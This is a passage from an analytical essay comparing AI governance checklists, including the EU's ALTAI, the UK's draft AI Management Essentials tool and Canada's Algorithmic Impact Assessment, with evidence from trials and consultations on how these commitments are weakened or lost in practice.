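ALTAI does cover environmental damage in some detail in a later section. Organisations say which negative effects they can identify, whether they evaluate them, and what they are doing to reduce them. In a similar section of the pilot list, the HLEG asked about mechanisms to measure the impact and gave the type of energy that data centres use as its example. The new examples, the amount of energy used and carbon emissions, are better because an organisation can report them as numbers. But the HLEG also added "where possible", which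 a company can use as a reason not to produce any numbers.

ALTAI no longer has a question specifically about animals, although the HLEG writes in the introduction to the same section that "other sentient beings" should count as stakeholders, a phrase it had also used in the guidelines. The maker of a farm robot that could injure livestock can therefore complete the whole list without being asked specifically about animals.

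The pilot list also contained two questions about systems that interact socially with people. One was whether the system encouraged people to develop attachment and empathy towards it. The other was whether it clearly signalled that its social interaction was simulated, and that it had no capacity for "understanding" or "feeling".

In ALTAI, the HLEG moved the questions on simulated social interaction from social impact to human agency. Organisations now say whether their system simulates social interaction, whether it could create attachment, stimulate addictive behaviour or manipulate people, and what they have done about each of those risks. The questions on addiction and manipulation widen the commitment considerably and address the harm itself, which a disclaimer might not prevent. But ALTAI drops the question on whether the system signals that its social interaction is simulated and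 that it has no feelings. A companion chatbot could pass ALTAI's questions on telling users that they are dealing with an AI and still assure a lonely user that it loves them.

The deleted idea survives at one large company, the software firm SAP. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes SAP's AI ethics policy, under which systems "shall clearly signal to end-users that the social interaction is simulated". The policy also forbids developing a system in a way that encourages users' affection or empathy. SAP very likely took this wording from the pilot list, because the two are very close and it had an employee in the HLEG. It has made binding on its own staff a commitment that the expert group removed from a voluntary questionnaire, which is evidence against the view that industry wanted every such commitment gone.

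### Questions that ALTAI added

An outsider with access to the organisation could verify the answers to several of the new questions, such as whether the people who oversee a system have been trained to do so and whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate. The same is true of whether it has undergone a penetration test, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Inside Privacy lists another practical question, about whether there is a procedure for results that the system marks as low-confidence. These questions are more concrete than the stop-button question, which ALTAI keeps without the pilot's follow-up on what the procedure does.

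The privacy questions became more specific by borrowing from the law. According to Inside Privacy, they name measures such as a data protection impact assessment, a data protection officer and data minimisation, and they cover the rights to withdraw consent, to object and to be forgotten. Organisations subject to the GDPR have to respect these anyway, so the questions give people no new protection, though they may help a small company learn what the law requires. Courts and regulators can also enforce these requirements, unlike most of those on the list.

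The HLEG added a question about whether the organisation had consulted affected communities, such as representatives of elderly or disabled people, on the right definition of fairness. This partly addresses the worry that developers will pick whichever definition suits them, but it gives them little help in choosing one. The SMIRK researchers complained that ALTAI requires a definition of fairness without proposing any, and they wanted recommendations for particular industries.

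Most of the new text concerns workers. ALTAI names trade unions and works councils among the representatives whom an employer should inform and consult before introducing a system. It also has questions on whether workers understand what the system can and cannot do, and whether the employer offers training in new skills. In the pilot list, the HLEG gave job loss and de-skilling as its two examples of work-related social harm. ALTAI has a question on de-skilling, with a follow-up on counter-measures, but no question that mentions job loss. A general question on whether the system affects "human work and work arrangements" could cover redundancies if the employer reads it that way.

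### The letter from the startups

Allied for Startups wrote to the HLEG about the pilot list after consulting 46 member associations. Its main concern was the burden on startups. It pointed out that a founder may also be the compliance officer and head of personnel, with little time for a long questionnaire. Startups are also, by definition, making something new, so questions written for existing products may not suit them.

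The letter gives four examples of questions that needed "further explanation and context": those on the environment and animals, the FRIA, signalling that social interaction is simulated, and identifying interests, values and trade-offs. The association didn't ask the HLEG to delete any of them. But it wrote that questions about good product design did not necessarily belong in the list, especially where other laws covered them, and that the list could focus on "AI-specific aspects" such as data bias and explainability. A drafter could easily have read that as a suggestion to cut questions.

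| Question named in the letter | What became of it in ALTAI |
|---|---|
| Risk to the environment or animals | The environment has its own questions, with examples; animals appear only as "other sentient beings" in an introduction. |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | It comes before the list, applies to every system and has sample questions. |
| Signalling that social interaction is simulated | The signal is gone; there are new questions on attachment, addiction and manipulation. |
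| Interests, values and trade-offs | A sub-question covers conflicts between requirements; interests and values are in an introduction. |

The FRIA was the only part that the HLEG changed exactly as the association had requested in its letter, by adding more explanation. The HLEG also met some of the association's general requests. The association wanted questions that lead to "actionable recommendations", and the web tool produces recommendations. The association also wanted questions that founders could quickly sort by relevance, and users of the final version can skip those that don't apply.

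The HLEG did not restrict ALTAI to aspects specific to AI, which was the association's most far-reaching request. It added questions on cybersecurity certificates, data protection law and staff training, all of which also apply to ordinary software. It also kept the seven requirements as the structure, although the association's letter had suggested arranging the list by stages of product development. In 2021, the SMIRK researchers were still recommending separate versions of the list for different stages.

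The letter may therefore have influenced the four questions, but this is unproven. It responds to the pilot version, predates ALTAI and is addressed to the HLEG's members. But no published minutes or drafts show that they acted on it, and none of its distinctive phrases appear in the new text. Its complaints about cost, structure and overlap with existing law match the areas the HLEG says the feedback pointed to, but with more than 350 participants, many others may have made them too. The two clearest losses, the animals and the signal, go beyond anything the letter requested.

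The trade association DigitalEurope makes a much bolder claim about its own influence. In its press release *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020), its head, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, says she is proud of the association's "instrumental role" in designing and developing ALTAI. She sat in the expert group, so this is better evidence of influence than a letter from outside. But the association has an interest in impressing its members, and the press release doesn't name any question that the association added, changed or removed.

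Other users wanted more from the list. The SMIRK researchers recommended adding references to existing safety and security standards, examples for particular industries, and concrete mechanisms for protecting privacy. They also wanted less repetition, because they found that most of the accountability questions overlapped with those on robustness or transparency, even though the HLEG had set out to remove duplicates. Prégent and Grinbaum still use the seven requirements in their training, but they added a portfolio of technical and organisational measures. These responses concern the final list, so they can't explain its wording, but they do show that brevity was not every user's priority.

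### The web tool and its disclaimers

The HLEG published ALTAI as a document and as a prototype website. A team led by the group's vice-chair built the site at the Insight Centre in Cork, according to AI4Europe's *ALTAI Assessment Tool*. The Insight Centre recommends completing the assessment as a team, with developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. Outsiders may join, but the suggested team does not include the people the system will make decisions about.

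The site colour-codes three kinds of question. Those on a white background cover the system's features, such as whether it learns by itself. Answers to the blue questions feed into the recommendations. In the red questions, the organisation rates its own compliance with the relevant requirement, and the site displays these ratings as a chart.

The recommendations are more useful than the chart because they depend on what the organisation has or hasn't done. The chart is a proxy based on the organisation's ratings of itself. The instructions don't describe any check of these red ratings against the other answers, so a company that has tested nothing for bias can apparently still give itself a high mark for fairness, and the quickest way to improve a chart is to rate more generously. An honest team can learn something from seeing where it rates itself lowest, but the chart is useless for comparing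 two companies because a strict team will look worse than a complacent one.

Several disclaimers limit what anyone can conclude from a completed list. The pilot version already included the warning that compliance with it "is not evidence of legal compliance". The Commission's page on the pilot adds that neither the guidelines nor the list creates legal rights or obligations towards third parties, and that the guidelines offer no guidance on lawfulness, the first component of trustworthy AI. For the final version, the members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) guarantee nothing and accept no liability for damage or lost profits if someone relies on the results. A notice on the HLEG's site also discourages users from entering personal information or intellectual property, which is sensible for a prototype but makes the site a poor place to keep the detailed evidence behind an answer.

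These warnings are hard to reconcile with how the HLEG and its members promoted the tool. On the same website, the group describes trustworthy AI as a foundation on which people can trust that systems are "lawful, ethical and robust". Bonefeld-Dahl called such self-assessments "exactly what businesses need to show they are responsible actors". Yet according to the instructions, the results are "solely meant" to help an organisation find areas for improvement, and the site shows them to nobody else. Inside Privacy also pointed out that when ALTAI came out, companies had no certification scheme for formally signalling that they followed the list. A company could publish its chart, but customers would have no way to check the ratings.

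## Checklists in use: what organisations did with them

People who examine the same system may give it very different ALTAI ratings. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, presented in August 2026, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud describe a trial on a product recommender for a Norwegian website where people buy and sell used goods. The three researchers, whose expertise covered human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, completed the web tool separately. A senior manager and a senior technical employee of the company completed it together.

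The researchers had practised on one section beforehand and compared notes on what its questions meant, but the charts still came out very different. The scale runs from 0 to 4. These are the approximate scores for two of the seven requirements:

| Assessor | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0 | 0 |
| Second researcher | 3 | 3 |
| Third researcher | 3 | below 1 |
| The company | 4 | 1 to 1.5 |

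The company gave the highest mark for transparency, although its own senior staff could not answer several questions about the recommender's internal workings. It gave itself only 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, so vanity probably does not explain the high mark. The assessors differed in what they knew, how they read the questions and what they valued, and the researchers could not separate these effects. One recommender on one website is weak evidence about ALTAI in general, but it does show that assessments of the same system can produce different charts.

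It is also unclear what users should do with the chart. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of ALTAI in SHAPES, a European project testing technology that helps people over 60 to live at home. Three of the project's seven pilots met the conditions for taking part, which included ethics approval. These three dealt with neurodegenerative disease, physical rehabilitation, and the exchange of health data across borders. One person completed the list for each pilot, and the researchers then held a workshop with each pilot's team. The partners called the tool reliable and easy to use, but because only one person assessed each pilot, they could not tell whether a second assessor would have reached the same scores.

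Robustness and safety was the weakest area in SHAPES, yet two of the three pilots received no recommendations on it. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a mixed business and technical team also got lower scores for human oversight and societal well-being but no recommendations on either. This is probably because the ratings and the recommendations come from different questions. Rajamäki and colleagues thought that a high score went with a large number of recommendations, although they also said that a 4 means "fully adequate". They complained that the tool's developers had not published the scoring method.

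The three pilots received 43 recommendations on fairness. The partners found the tool's advice long, repetitive and hard to apply, so the project replaced it with its own list of 50 entries. Some of these, such as "To avoid end-users' full trust in AI systems", are not much easier to apply.

A better tool could fix some of this, but commitments also get lost inside organisations, and the remedy depends on why. People may lack the information to answer a question, lack the time or authority to act on the answer, or be able to answer yes without changing the system.

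### Missing information

The Norwegian company had bought its recommender off the shelf. The researchers had no documentation of its training data, no analysis of its biases and no security test results, and the company could fill only some of these gaps. The gaps matter most for fairness, because the recommender uses people's demographic characteristics, among other things, which can lead to discrimination, and the assessors could judge it only from the outside.

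The web tool has no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess, and readers of the completed list cannot tell a guess from a tested answer. Tokas and colleagues chose not to ask the supplier for its documentation because they wanted to work under the conditions buyers normally face. Their trial shows what information a buyer may lack, but not whether the supplier would have refused a request for it.

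ALTAI is meant for deployers as well as developers, but many of its questions are written for organisations that built the system themselves. The company told the researchers the exercise was "very little useful" for judging the recommender's quality. ALTAI's advice to provide a stop button makes little sense for an online shop.

The *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, a draft questionnaire from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives buyers more attention. Its questions cover whether a firm requests and receives documentation from its suppliers, has records of all the data used to train the systems it buys, and has checked that data for harmful bias. However, a firm with no records for any of its systems skips the question about bias, so the firms that know least about what they have bought answer fewer questions. Respondents to the public consultation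 on the draft, which DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) summarises, pointed out that buyers often can't see a supplier's training data or internal processes, and suggested a separate set of questions for buyers.

Researchers may also lack information because nobody yet knows how people will use their work. Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, tested a version of ALTAI in the Human Brain Project, an EU-funded programme with more than 500 people. After an ethics review in January 2021, the project had to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness, so they turned the list into an online survey. Of the 115 responses they analysed, 75 came from people who said they did not work with AI. Another 26 said their AI was not significant, meaning it was not designed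 to interact with people or make decisions in ways that affect them, which left 14 people to answer the ethical questions.

Most of those who dropped out may have been right to do so. But respondents decided for themselves whether the definitions covered their work, and Stahl and Leach found that some were unsure. Someone whose system is covered can therefore leave a self-assessment before reaching the first question about its risks.

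The 14 who remained often passed the responsibility on. They wrote that a risk depended on the application, that users had signed an agreement, or that doctors would make the final decision. One thought the system "too far from an end-product" to worry about accessibility. Another expected a robot arm to get a shut-down mechanism later. Some of this is reasonable in basic research, provided someone asks again once there is a product. Stahl and Leach planned to keep working with the respondents.

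Other answers are harder to excuse. Three respondents said their system might produce discriminatory results. To describe the measures against this, one of them wrote only "Fundamental problem of AI". A respondent whose project had no ethics mechanism explained that the team was training a neural network and had no ethical concerns.

Only 14 people answered, so their answers show what can go wrong but not how often. Stahl and Leach also changed some of the questions, did no separate fundamental rights assessment, and surveyed individuals although the HLEG recommends using teams. They expect other research projects to take the same shortcut, because the EU's research programme strongly encourages applicants working on AI to use ALTAI, and sending the questions to the experts is the obvious way to do it.

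The Kempelen Institute, a research institute in Bratislava, responded to such gaps by adding steps around the list. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, draw on its assessments with AI teams, including makers of facial recognition and of software that detects sentiment in social media posts. They would keep ALTAI as the core and make three additions:

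- A map of the people the system affects, directly or indirectly. The team places each group according to how much the system could help or harm it and how aware the group is of this.
- A map of where data comes from and where it goes. ALTAI's general questions about privacy had often failed to help teams find specific problems, such as public web data that people no longer consider fair to collect.
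- A table of risks. For each risk, the team records who suffers most, how likely and how severe the harm is, and what it will do about it.

The data map addresses missing information most directly, since a team that draws one will see what it doesn't know. The table makes up for recommendations such as "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", which give an engineer no starting point. Both additions sound sensible, but this is a position paper, and it gives no number of teams and no comparison between teams that used the additions and teams that did not.

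### Missing time and authority

More documentation does not help if the people who find a problem can't do anything about it. For example, Gavornik and colleagues published part of the Kempelen Institute's risk table for a facial recognition system. The most serious risk in that part is that people will have no alternative to being identified, which the table rates 5 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The developer doesn't own the building, so the countermeasure is only a set of guidelines suggesting that the companies installing the system provide a separate entrance.

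In SHAPES, the assessors had trouble convincing the AI tool suppliers to address all of ALTAI's findings. Rajamäki and colleagues link this to a lack of regulation that the assessors could have cited.

Employees can also lack authority inside their own company. Many practitioners said so in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, worked with 48 people from 12 technology companies, including product managers, engineers and designers. They began with 14 interviews and drafted a checklist covering six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after release. Then 38 people took part in 27 workshops, where they used sticky notes to suggest additions, deletions and new wording, and coloured dots to mark the items that would be easy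 or hard for their team. The researchers revised the checklist after each of the two rounds of workshops.

Participants wanted a checklist that fitted into their team's existing reviews. They also asked for templates, worked examples and the ability to adapt the list to their own product. Some worried that a team could meet numerical targets without making anything fairer, so the checklist sets no thresholds. Instead, teams scrutinize their plans for possible harms and define their own fairness criteria. This keeps them from gaming a fixed target, but they can still choose criteria that their product already meets.

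Participants thought it would be particularly difficult to consult a wide range of people and to monitor fairness after release. They lacked the resources, and sometimes the methods, for consultation, and their companies typically tracked revenue, speed and the number of users but had no process for tracking fairness. The researchers kept both tasks in the checklist and included consultation at every stage. In *AI Fairness Checklist*, the version Microsoft published, Madaio, Stark and colleagues also warn that a team checking one group at a time may miss harm to people who belong to several.

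The main obstacle was the pace of work. "I get paid to go fast," said one participant, whose competitors released something new every week. Teams usually depended on a few committed individuals to raise fairness. One described being "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that raising it would hurt their careers. A designer recalled senior staff telling junior colleagues to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences, advice that is easier to give from a senior position. When time ran short, teams dropped whatever was not part of the official process.

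One argument for checklists is that they can make fairness an official step, so the person who raises it is doing their job rather than making trouble. Participants compared this to the "big red button" in software security, which lets someone halt a release. But they thought a checklist would work only if managers gave people time for it and rewarded them for using it. Madaio and colleagues cite a warning from aviation, where pilots missed critical actions because they skipped checklist items they considered redundant or ran several together.

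This study is good evidence of the obstacles employees expect. It does not show whether the checklist makes products fairer, because the researchers did not follow a product through it. Instead, participants helped design the checklist and imagined how their companies would introduce it. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts, which probably brought in people who already cared about fairness. Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt the checklist (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*), since general-purpose lists are often not specific enough to use.

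### Consulting the people affected

Consultation is a useful commitment to check because ALTAI, the Microsoft list and many other guidelines include it. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the reasons for consultation given in 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with what companies do. Of these organisations, 26 wanted consultation to shift some power over decisions towards people outside the company. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

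Companies mostly consulted their users. In the survey, 58% of respondents said their company had involved typical users, and 23% said it had involved outside experts in the field. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% said their company had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% said their company had involved the public. This means that at most about one in seven of the companies whose systems affected the public had involved it.

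Kallina and colleagues also tested whether companies were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. The gap between 28% and 4% is better evidence than this result, because 4% of 130 is about five people, and a test on so few could easily miss a real difference.

Companies gave mainly commercial reasons. More than half of the respondents wanted to understand people's needs, and 48% wanted a product easier to use, but only 11% wanted to give a say to those the system affected. Companies usually tried out prototypes and tested usability, and by that stage a company has settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out that purpose with users or other affected people. One interviewee felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

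Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. It shows a prototype to recruiters and moves a button they dislike, but doesn't speak to any applicants. The firm could still truthfully answer yes to ALTAI's question about whether the team has engaged with the people who will use the system or be subject to it. ALTAI's question about involving the widest range of stakeholders is harder to satisfy, but a firm can still consult people too late to affect the system's purpose.

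Authority is also part of the problem. When asked who decided whom to involve, 44% of respondents named the developers, 35% top management and 35% the legal department, but only 14% named someone responsible for ethics. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management reacted only to the danger of bad press.

The survey did not cover whether companies used checklists, so it can't show what difference a list makes. The respondents were mostly men and mostly in the UK, and 99 of them came from a website that pays people to take part in research. Kallina and colleagues suspect that the real picture is worse, because they had advertised it as a survey about stakeholders. They see more hope in law. Only 28% of respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for consulting people, but those who did ranked them second in importance.

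### Fairness as the firm defines it

The wording of a question can make it just as easy to answer "yes". In the fairness section of DSIT's draft, a firm whose AI directly affects individuals first states whether it has clear definitions of fairness for these systems. It then states whether it has a way of spotting unfairness in them, based on what the draft calls "your definitions of fairness". The remaining questions cover whether it monitors fairness over time and how often it reviews its procedures.

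A lender might define fairness as applying the same minimum credit score to everyone, and have an employee confirm once a year that the minimum is still the same for all applicants. It could then answer yes to every question in the section, even if the score is consistently wrong about recent immigrants. The draft describes fairness as a principle found in equality, human rights and consumer law, but the questions do not require the firm's definition to match any of these. A firm with no definition skips the rest of the section, so it never has to say that it cannot detect unfairness.

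One defence of this wording is that the draft was for firms of every kind, and no single definition of fairness would suit a bank, a hospital and a maker of image generators. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) also states that the tool, like the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, assesses an organisation's processes and not its products. A firm that has never thought about fairness would at least have to write something down. But a customer who sees only yes answers learns very little about whether the lender treats people fairly.

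Some other questions in the draft rely less on the firm's own standards. One is whether the firm has processes for meeting regulatory requirements to counter bias. Another is whether it has defined conditions under which it must stop developing or using a system. The HLEG had removed questions of that kind from its own list, so the British draft is stronger here, although the firm still chooses the conditions.

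DSIT published the draft in November 2024 and received 65 responses by the end of January 2025. Most respondents liked it, and most found no question entirely unnecessary. Respondents mainly asked for plainer language, templates, advice on how to improve, and different routes through the questions depending on a firm's size and whether it builds or buys AI. Several wanted more on fairness and transparency, and some wanted closer links to the law. In the University of Southampton's *Responsible AI UK Response to the AIME Tool Consultation*, a research network asked for clearer terms and for questions on accountability. A few respondents objected to questions about how often a firm reviews its policies, saying that the quality of a review matters more than its date. Frequency is a poor proxy for quality, since a firm can review a bad policy regularly without improving it.

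The government had also suggested requiring companies that sell it AI to complete the questionnaire. An "overwhelming majority" of respondents thought this would encourage good practice, although DSIT gives no figure. They added that someone would have to audit the answers. Most also accepted that the requirement could put small firms at a disadvantage, and CIPD, the professional body for human resources, called for more support for these firms in *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*.

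When the government opened the consultation, it said it would use the feedback to refine the *AI Management Essentials tool*. In February 2026 it announced that it would not publish the tool and so would not require suppliers to use it. Future guidance will focus on basic measures for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. DSIT also declined to link it to particular laws or standards, because these change too quickly.

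DSIT's explanation is that one set of questions could not serve firms of such different sizes and roles. Respondents did make that criticism, but many of them suggested several routes through the tool, and by DSIT's own summary they did not ask for its withdrawal. The summary also includes no complaint about firms using their own definition of fairness, and the government never produced a revised question.

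### Discussion as a result

The people who tried these lists often valued the conversation more than the result. Tokas and colleagues distrusted their four charts but found that the work gave them a shared understanding of the requirements and revealed concerns. The company got little out of the exercise but still called it thorough. Stahl and Leach had much less promising answers to work with but reached a similar view. They would keep ALTAI to make researchers aware of ethical issues, as long as nobody treats it as the whole solution. Gavornik and colleagues got more from the questions, as a starting point for debate, than from the recommendations.

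Madaio and colleagues explain why this might be so by comparing kinds of checklist. In surgery and aviation, a checklist often reminds people of steps everyone already agrees on. Structural engineers also use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. Fairness in AI is closer to the engineers' case, since people disagree about what it means and there may be no agreed technical step to remember.

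All of this evidence is the impressions of people who ran or took part in the exercises, many of whom study AI ethics for a living. None of these studies compared a system before and after its makers discussed a checklist. A team that spends an afternoon arguing about fairness may plausibly build something better, but it may also release the product unchanged.

The discussion also depends on how an organisation uses the list. The Human Brain Project's respondents filled in their surveys alone, so nobody was there to question the claim that a neural network raises no ethical concerns. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* argues that no single specialist can answer all of ALTAI's questions about a hospital system. Tokas and colleagues recommend bringing in developers, operators and user representatives, and recording their disagreements and assumptions. For now, a team has to record most of these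 on paper, because the web tool has little room for doubts or assumptions.

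## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: turning answers into a score

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), whose score determines which safeguards they have to adopt. An organisation that gets a poor chart from ALTAI faces no consequences. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets management rules for departments, requires the AIA in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. A department completes the AIA when it starts designing a system that will make or support decisions about people, and again before launch. It publishes the second result.

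The directive puts into practice principles that Canadian courts already enforced. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists them as transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness. Procedural fairness means, among other things, that someone refused a benefit can learn the reasons and challenge the decision.

### The questions and their points

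According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated on 28 May 2026, the tool has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to control the risks. The tool adds up risk and mitigation points separately. The table compares the current maximums with those in the 2023 edition.

| Area | Questions, 2023 | Maximum points, 2023 | Questions, 2026 | Maximum points, 2026 |
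|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 16 | 27 | 10 | 22 |
| System | 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 10 | 44 | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **51** | **126** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 32 | 44 | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **34** | **46** | **41** | **77** |

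The questionnaire has grown from about 57 questions in an early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, to 106 in the current one. Consultation now carries much more weight than it did in 2023. In both editions, however, the questions about data are worth slightly more than the questions about what the decision does to people.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions but not the points for each answer. Some risk questions are factual, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret, while others call for judgement. The department grades the impact on rights, health, economic interests and several other matters from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explains its choice. If tests show that the system works less well for some groups, the department states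 whether the difference is "justified", a word the questionnaire doesn't define.

Other questions cover whether to automate at all. The department states whether it considered an alternative without automation, what would happen if it did not deploy the system, and which trade-offs it considered between its clients' interests and its own objectives. The Canadian questionnaire is stronger on this point than the HLEG's list, because the HLEG had cut its question about why an organisation was using a particular system.

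Most of the mitigation questions need only a yes or no answer. Many are about records, such as whether an audit trail covers every recommendation, whether it identifies the version of the system behind each decision, and whether the department has a documented process for dealing with unreliable data. Others cover protections that an applicant would notice, such as a way to challenge the decision. The department answers the questions at the design stage based on what it plans to do, and again before launch based on what it has done.

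A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is a sensible precaution for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one. The 2025 text does include an "unsure" option for a few questions, such as whether the training data contains biases, and the department must then explain why it is unsure. The instruction to answer each question has also become weaker, changing from "must be answered" in 2023 to "should be" now.

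### What each level requires

The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts a system at one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% or more.

An appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the duties for each level. This section uses the 2023 wording. After a fourth review, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set that wording beside changes proposed in November 2024. The current AIA page refers to a second reporting duty that was in the proposal but not in the 2023 text, so the government evidently adopted part of the proposal. Some of the section numbers differ, so the final text is not identical to the proposal. The table shows the main duties, which are the same in the 2023 text and the proposal except for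 those on approval.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual, for anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
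| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Approval | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister in the proposal | As Level I | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The reviewing expert may be an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a government specialist or a contractor the department pays. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on the review where possible, but does not require it.

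Some duties apply at every level. A department must consult its lawyers, test the system and its data for unintended bias, monitor the results, and offer people any available way to challenge a decision.

### One point of mitigation

The tool deducts 15% from a department's raw risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and deducts nothing otherwise. The resulting score determines the level. The 2023 edition had the same rule.

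Suppose a department plans a system to decide disability benefit claims, and its answers add up to 88 of 169 risk points. That is 52%, which puts the system at Level III. The department needs at least 61.6 of 77 mitigation points to get the discount. If it has 61, the risk score stays at 52%, but one more point earns the full discount of 13.2 risk points. That leaves 74.8 risk points, or 44%, and the system drops to Level II.

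At Level III, an official would have had to make the final decision on every claim, whereas a Level II system can refuse a claim by itself. Under the November 2024 proposal, people would still check the quality of a Level II system's work and could override it, but nobody would have to look at a claim before the refusal went out. The deputy head's approval is also no longer needed. Under the 2023 text, staff would no longer have to take training courses but would still get documentation. One expert is enough for peer review at either level, and the claimant keeps the right to an individual explanation.

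The discount can have this effect on any system with a raw score from 51% to just under 59%. It can also move a system from Level IV to Level III, but only if the raw score is no higher than about 88%. That system would then need one reviewer instead of two, and the deputy head could approve it without the Treasury Board.

### What a total can hide

A principle such as "a person must decide whether someone loses a disability benefit" applies regardless of how well the department keeps its records, but in the AIA, good records can help to remove that requirement. The score reduction depends only on the mitigation total, so the safeguards that count toward it need not address the risks that raised the score. A department could qualify for the reduction with strong answers on audit trails, security and privacy, even if the main danger is that the system misjudges people with rare conditions.

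A department could even get the discount without consulting anyone, although consultation has gained weight since 2023. Consultation carries 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department with none of them can still earn the other 67, or 87%.

Departments also appear to earn points for things they have to do anyway. The directive requires them to document decisions, test for bias and tell people how to challenge a decision, and the mitigation questions cover all of these. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change that level. But a department can lower its score by promising some of the same measures in the questionnaire, before the tool assigns a level.

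The total can also obscure serious risks when no discount applies. A system with the maximum of 52 points for impact, and none in any other area, would score 31% and be placed at Level II. This is an extreme case, because a system that can do lasting harm to people will usually also score points in other areas, such as its use of personal data. Still, a system with 52 points for impact would need roughly 35 more from other areas to reach Level III, where a human has to make the decision. The government has changed its description of the levels to fit this arithmetic better. The 2023 edition distinguished them by how reversible and long-lasting a decision's effects were, and the current page adds the context in which the system operates and the risks of its data.

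The discount can reasonably be defended because some safeguards reduce harm. A quick and fair appeal, for example, makes a wrong refusal easier to correct. Without a reward, a department might also do only the minimum. The 15% deduction is modest and cannot lower a system by more than one level. A rule that linked each safeguard to a particular risk would keep these advantages, but it would be harder to write and score. The EU's FRIA avoids the problem by producing no score.

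### Why the government grades the duties

The Secretariat's stated reason is that the requirements should be proportionate to the likely impact. This has a basis in Canadian law. Under the directive's definition of procedural fairness, the law requires more or less of it depending on how significant a decision is and how it affects people's rights and interests. A flat rule would treat a fishing licence like an immigration case. The directive is also meant to make decisions more efficient and consistent, and much of the efficiency gain would be lost if an official had to confirm every routine approval.

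Public trust was another reason. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the 2018 paper that proposed the tool, cites an Ipsos poll in which only 22% of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms for personnel decisions. The figure was 28% for using AI to carry out policies, such as those on who can immigrate, and 30% for letting algorithms decide who gets government support. The paper concludes that the government has to align ethics and innovation.

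These are good reasons for stricter rules where more is at stake, but weaker reasons for the discount, because a refusal matters just as much to a claimant whether or not the department keeps a good audit trail.

### What the revisions changed

A draft of the guidance, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, required Level II systems to be approved by a board that reviews the government's technology projects. By 2023, they no longer needed approval. The 2024 proposal would restore a weaker form of approval, from the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, who is also responsible for completing the AIA.

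The publication rules became stricter in 2023. The earlier directive (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) required departments to complete the AIA before launch and release the results, but set no deadline for the release. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* noted this problem and added that departments did not have to publish their peer reviews. The 2023 text requires them to publish both before launch, although a plain-language summary of the review is enough. The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* reports that the same revision extended the rules to internal services such as hiring. The Canadian records show a complaint about publication followed by a matching change, which the HLEG's records do not show for most of its edits.

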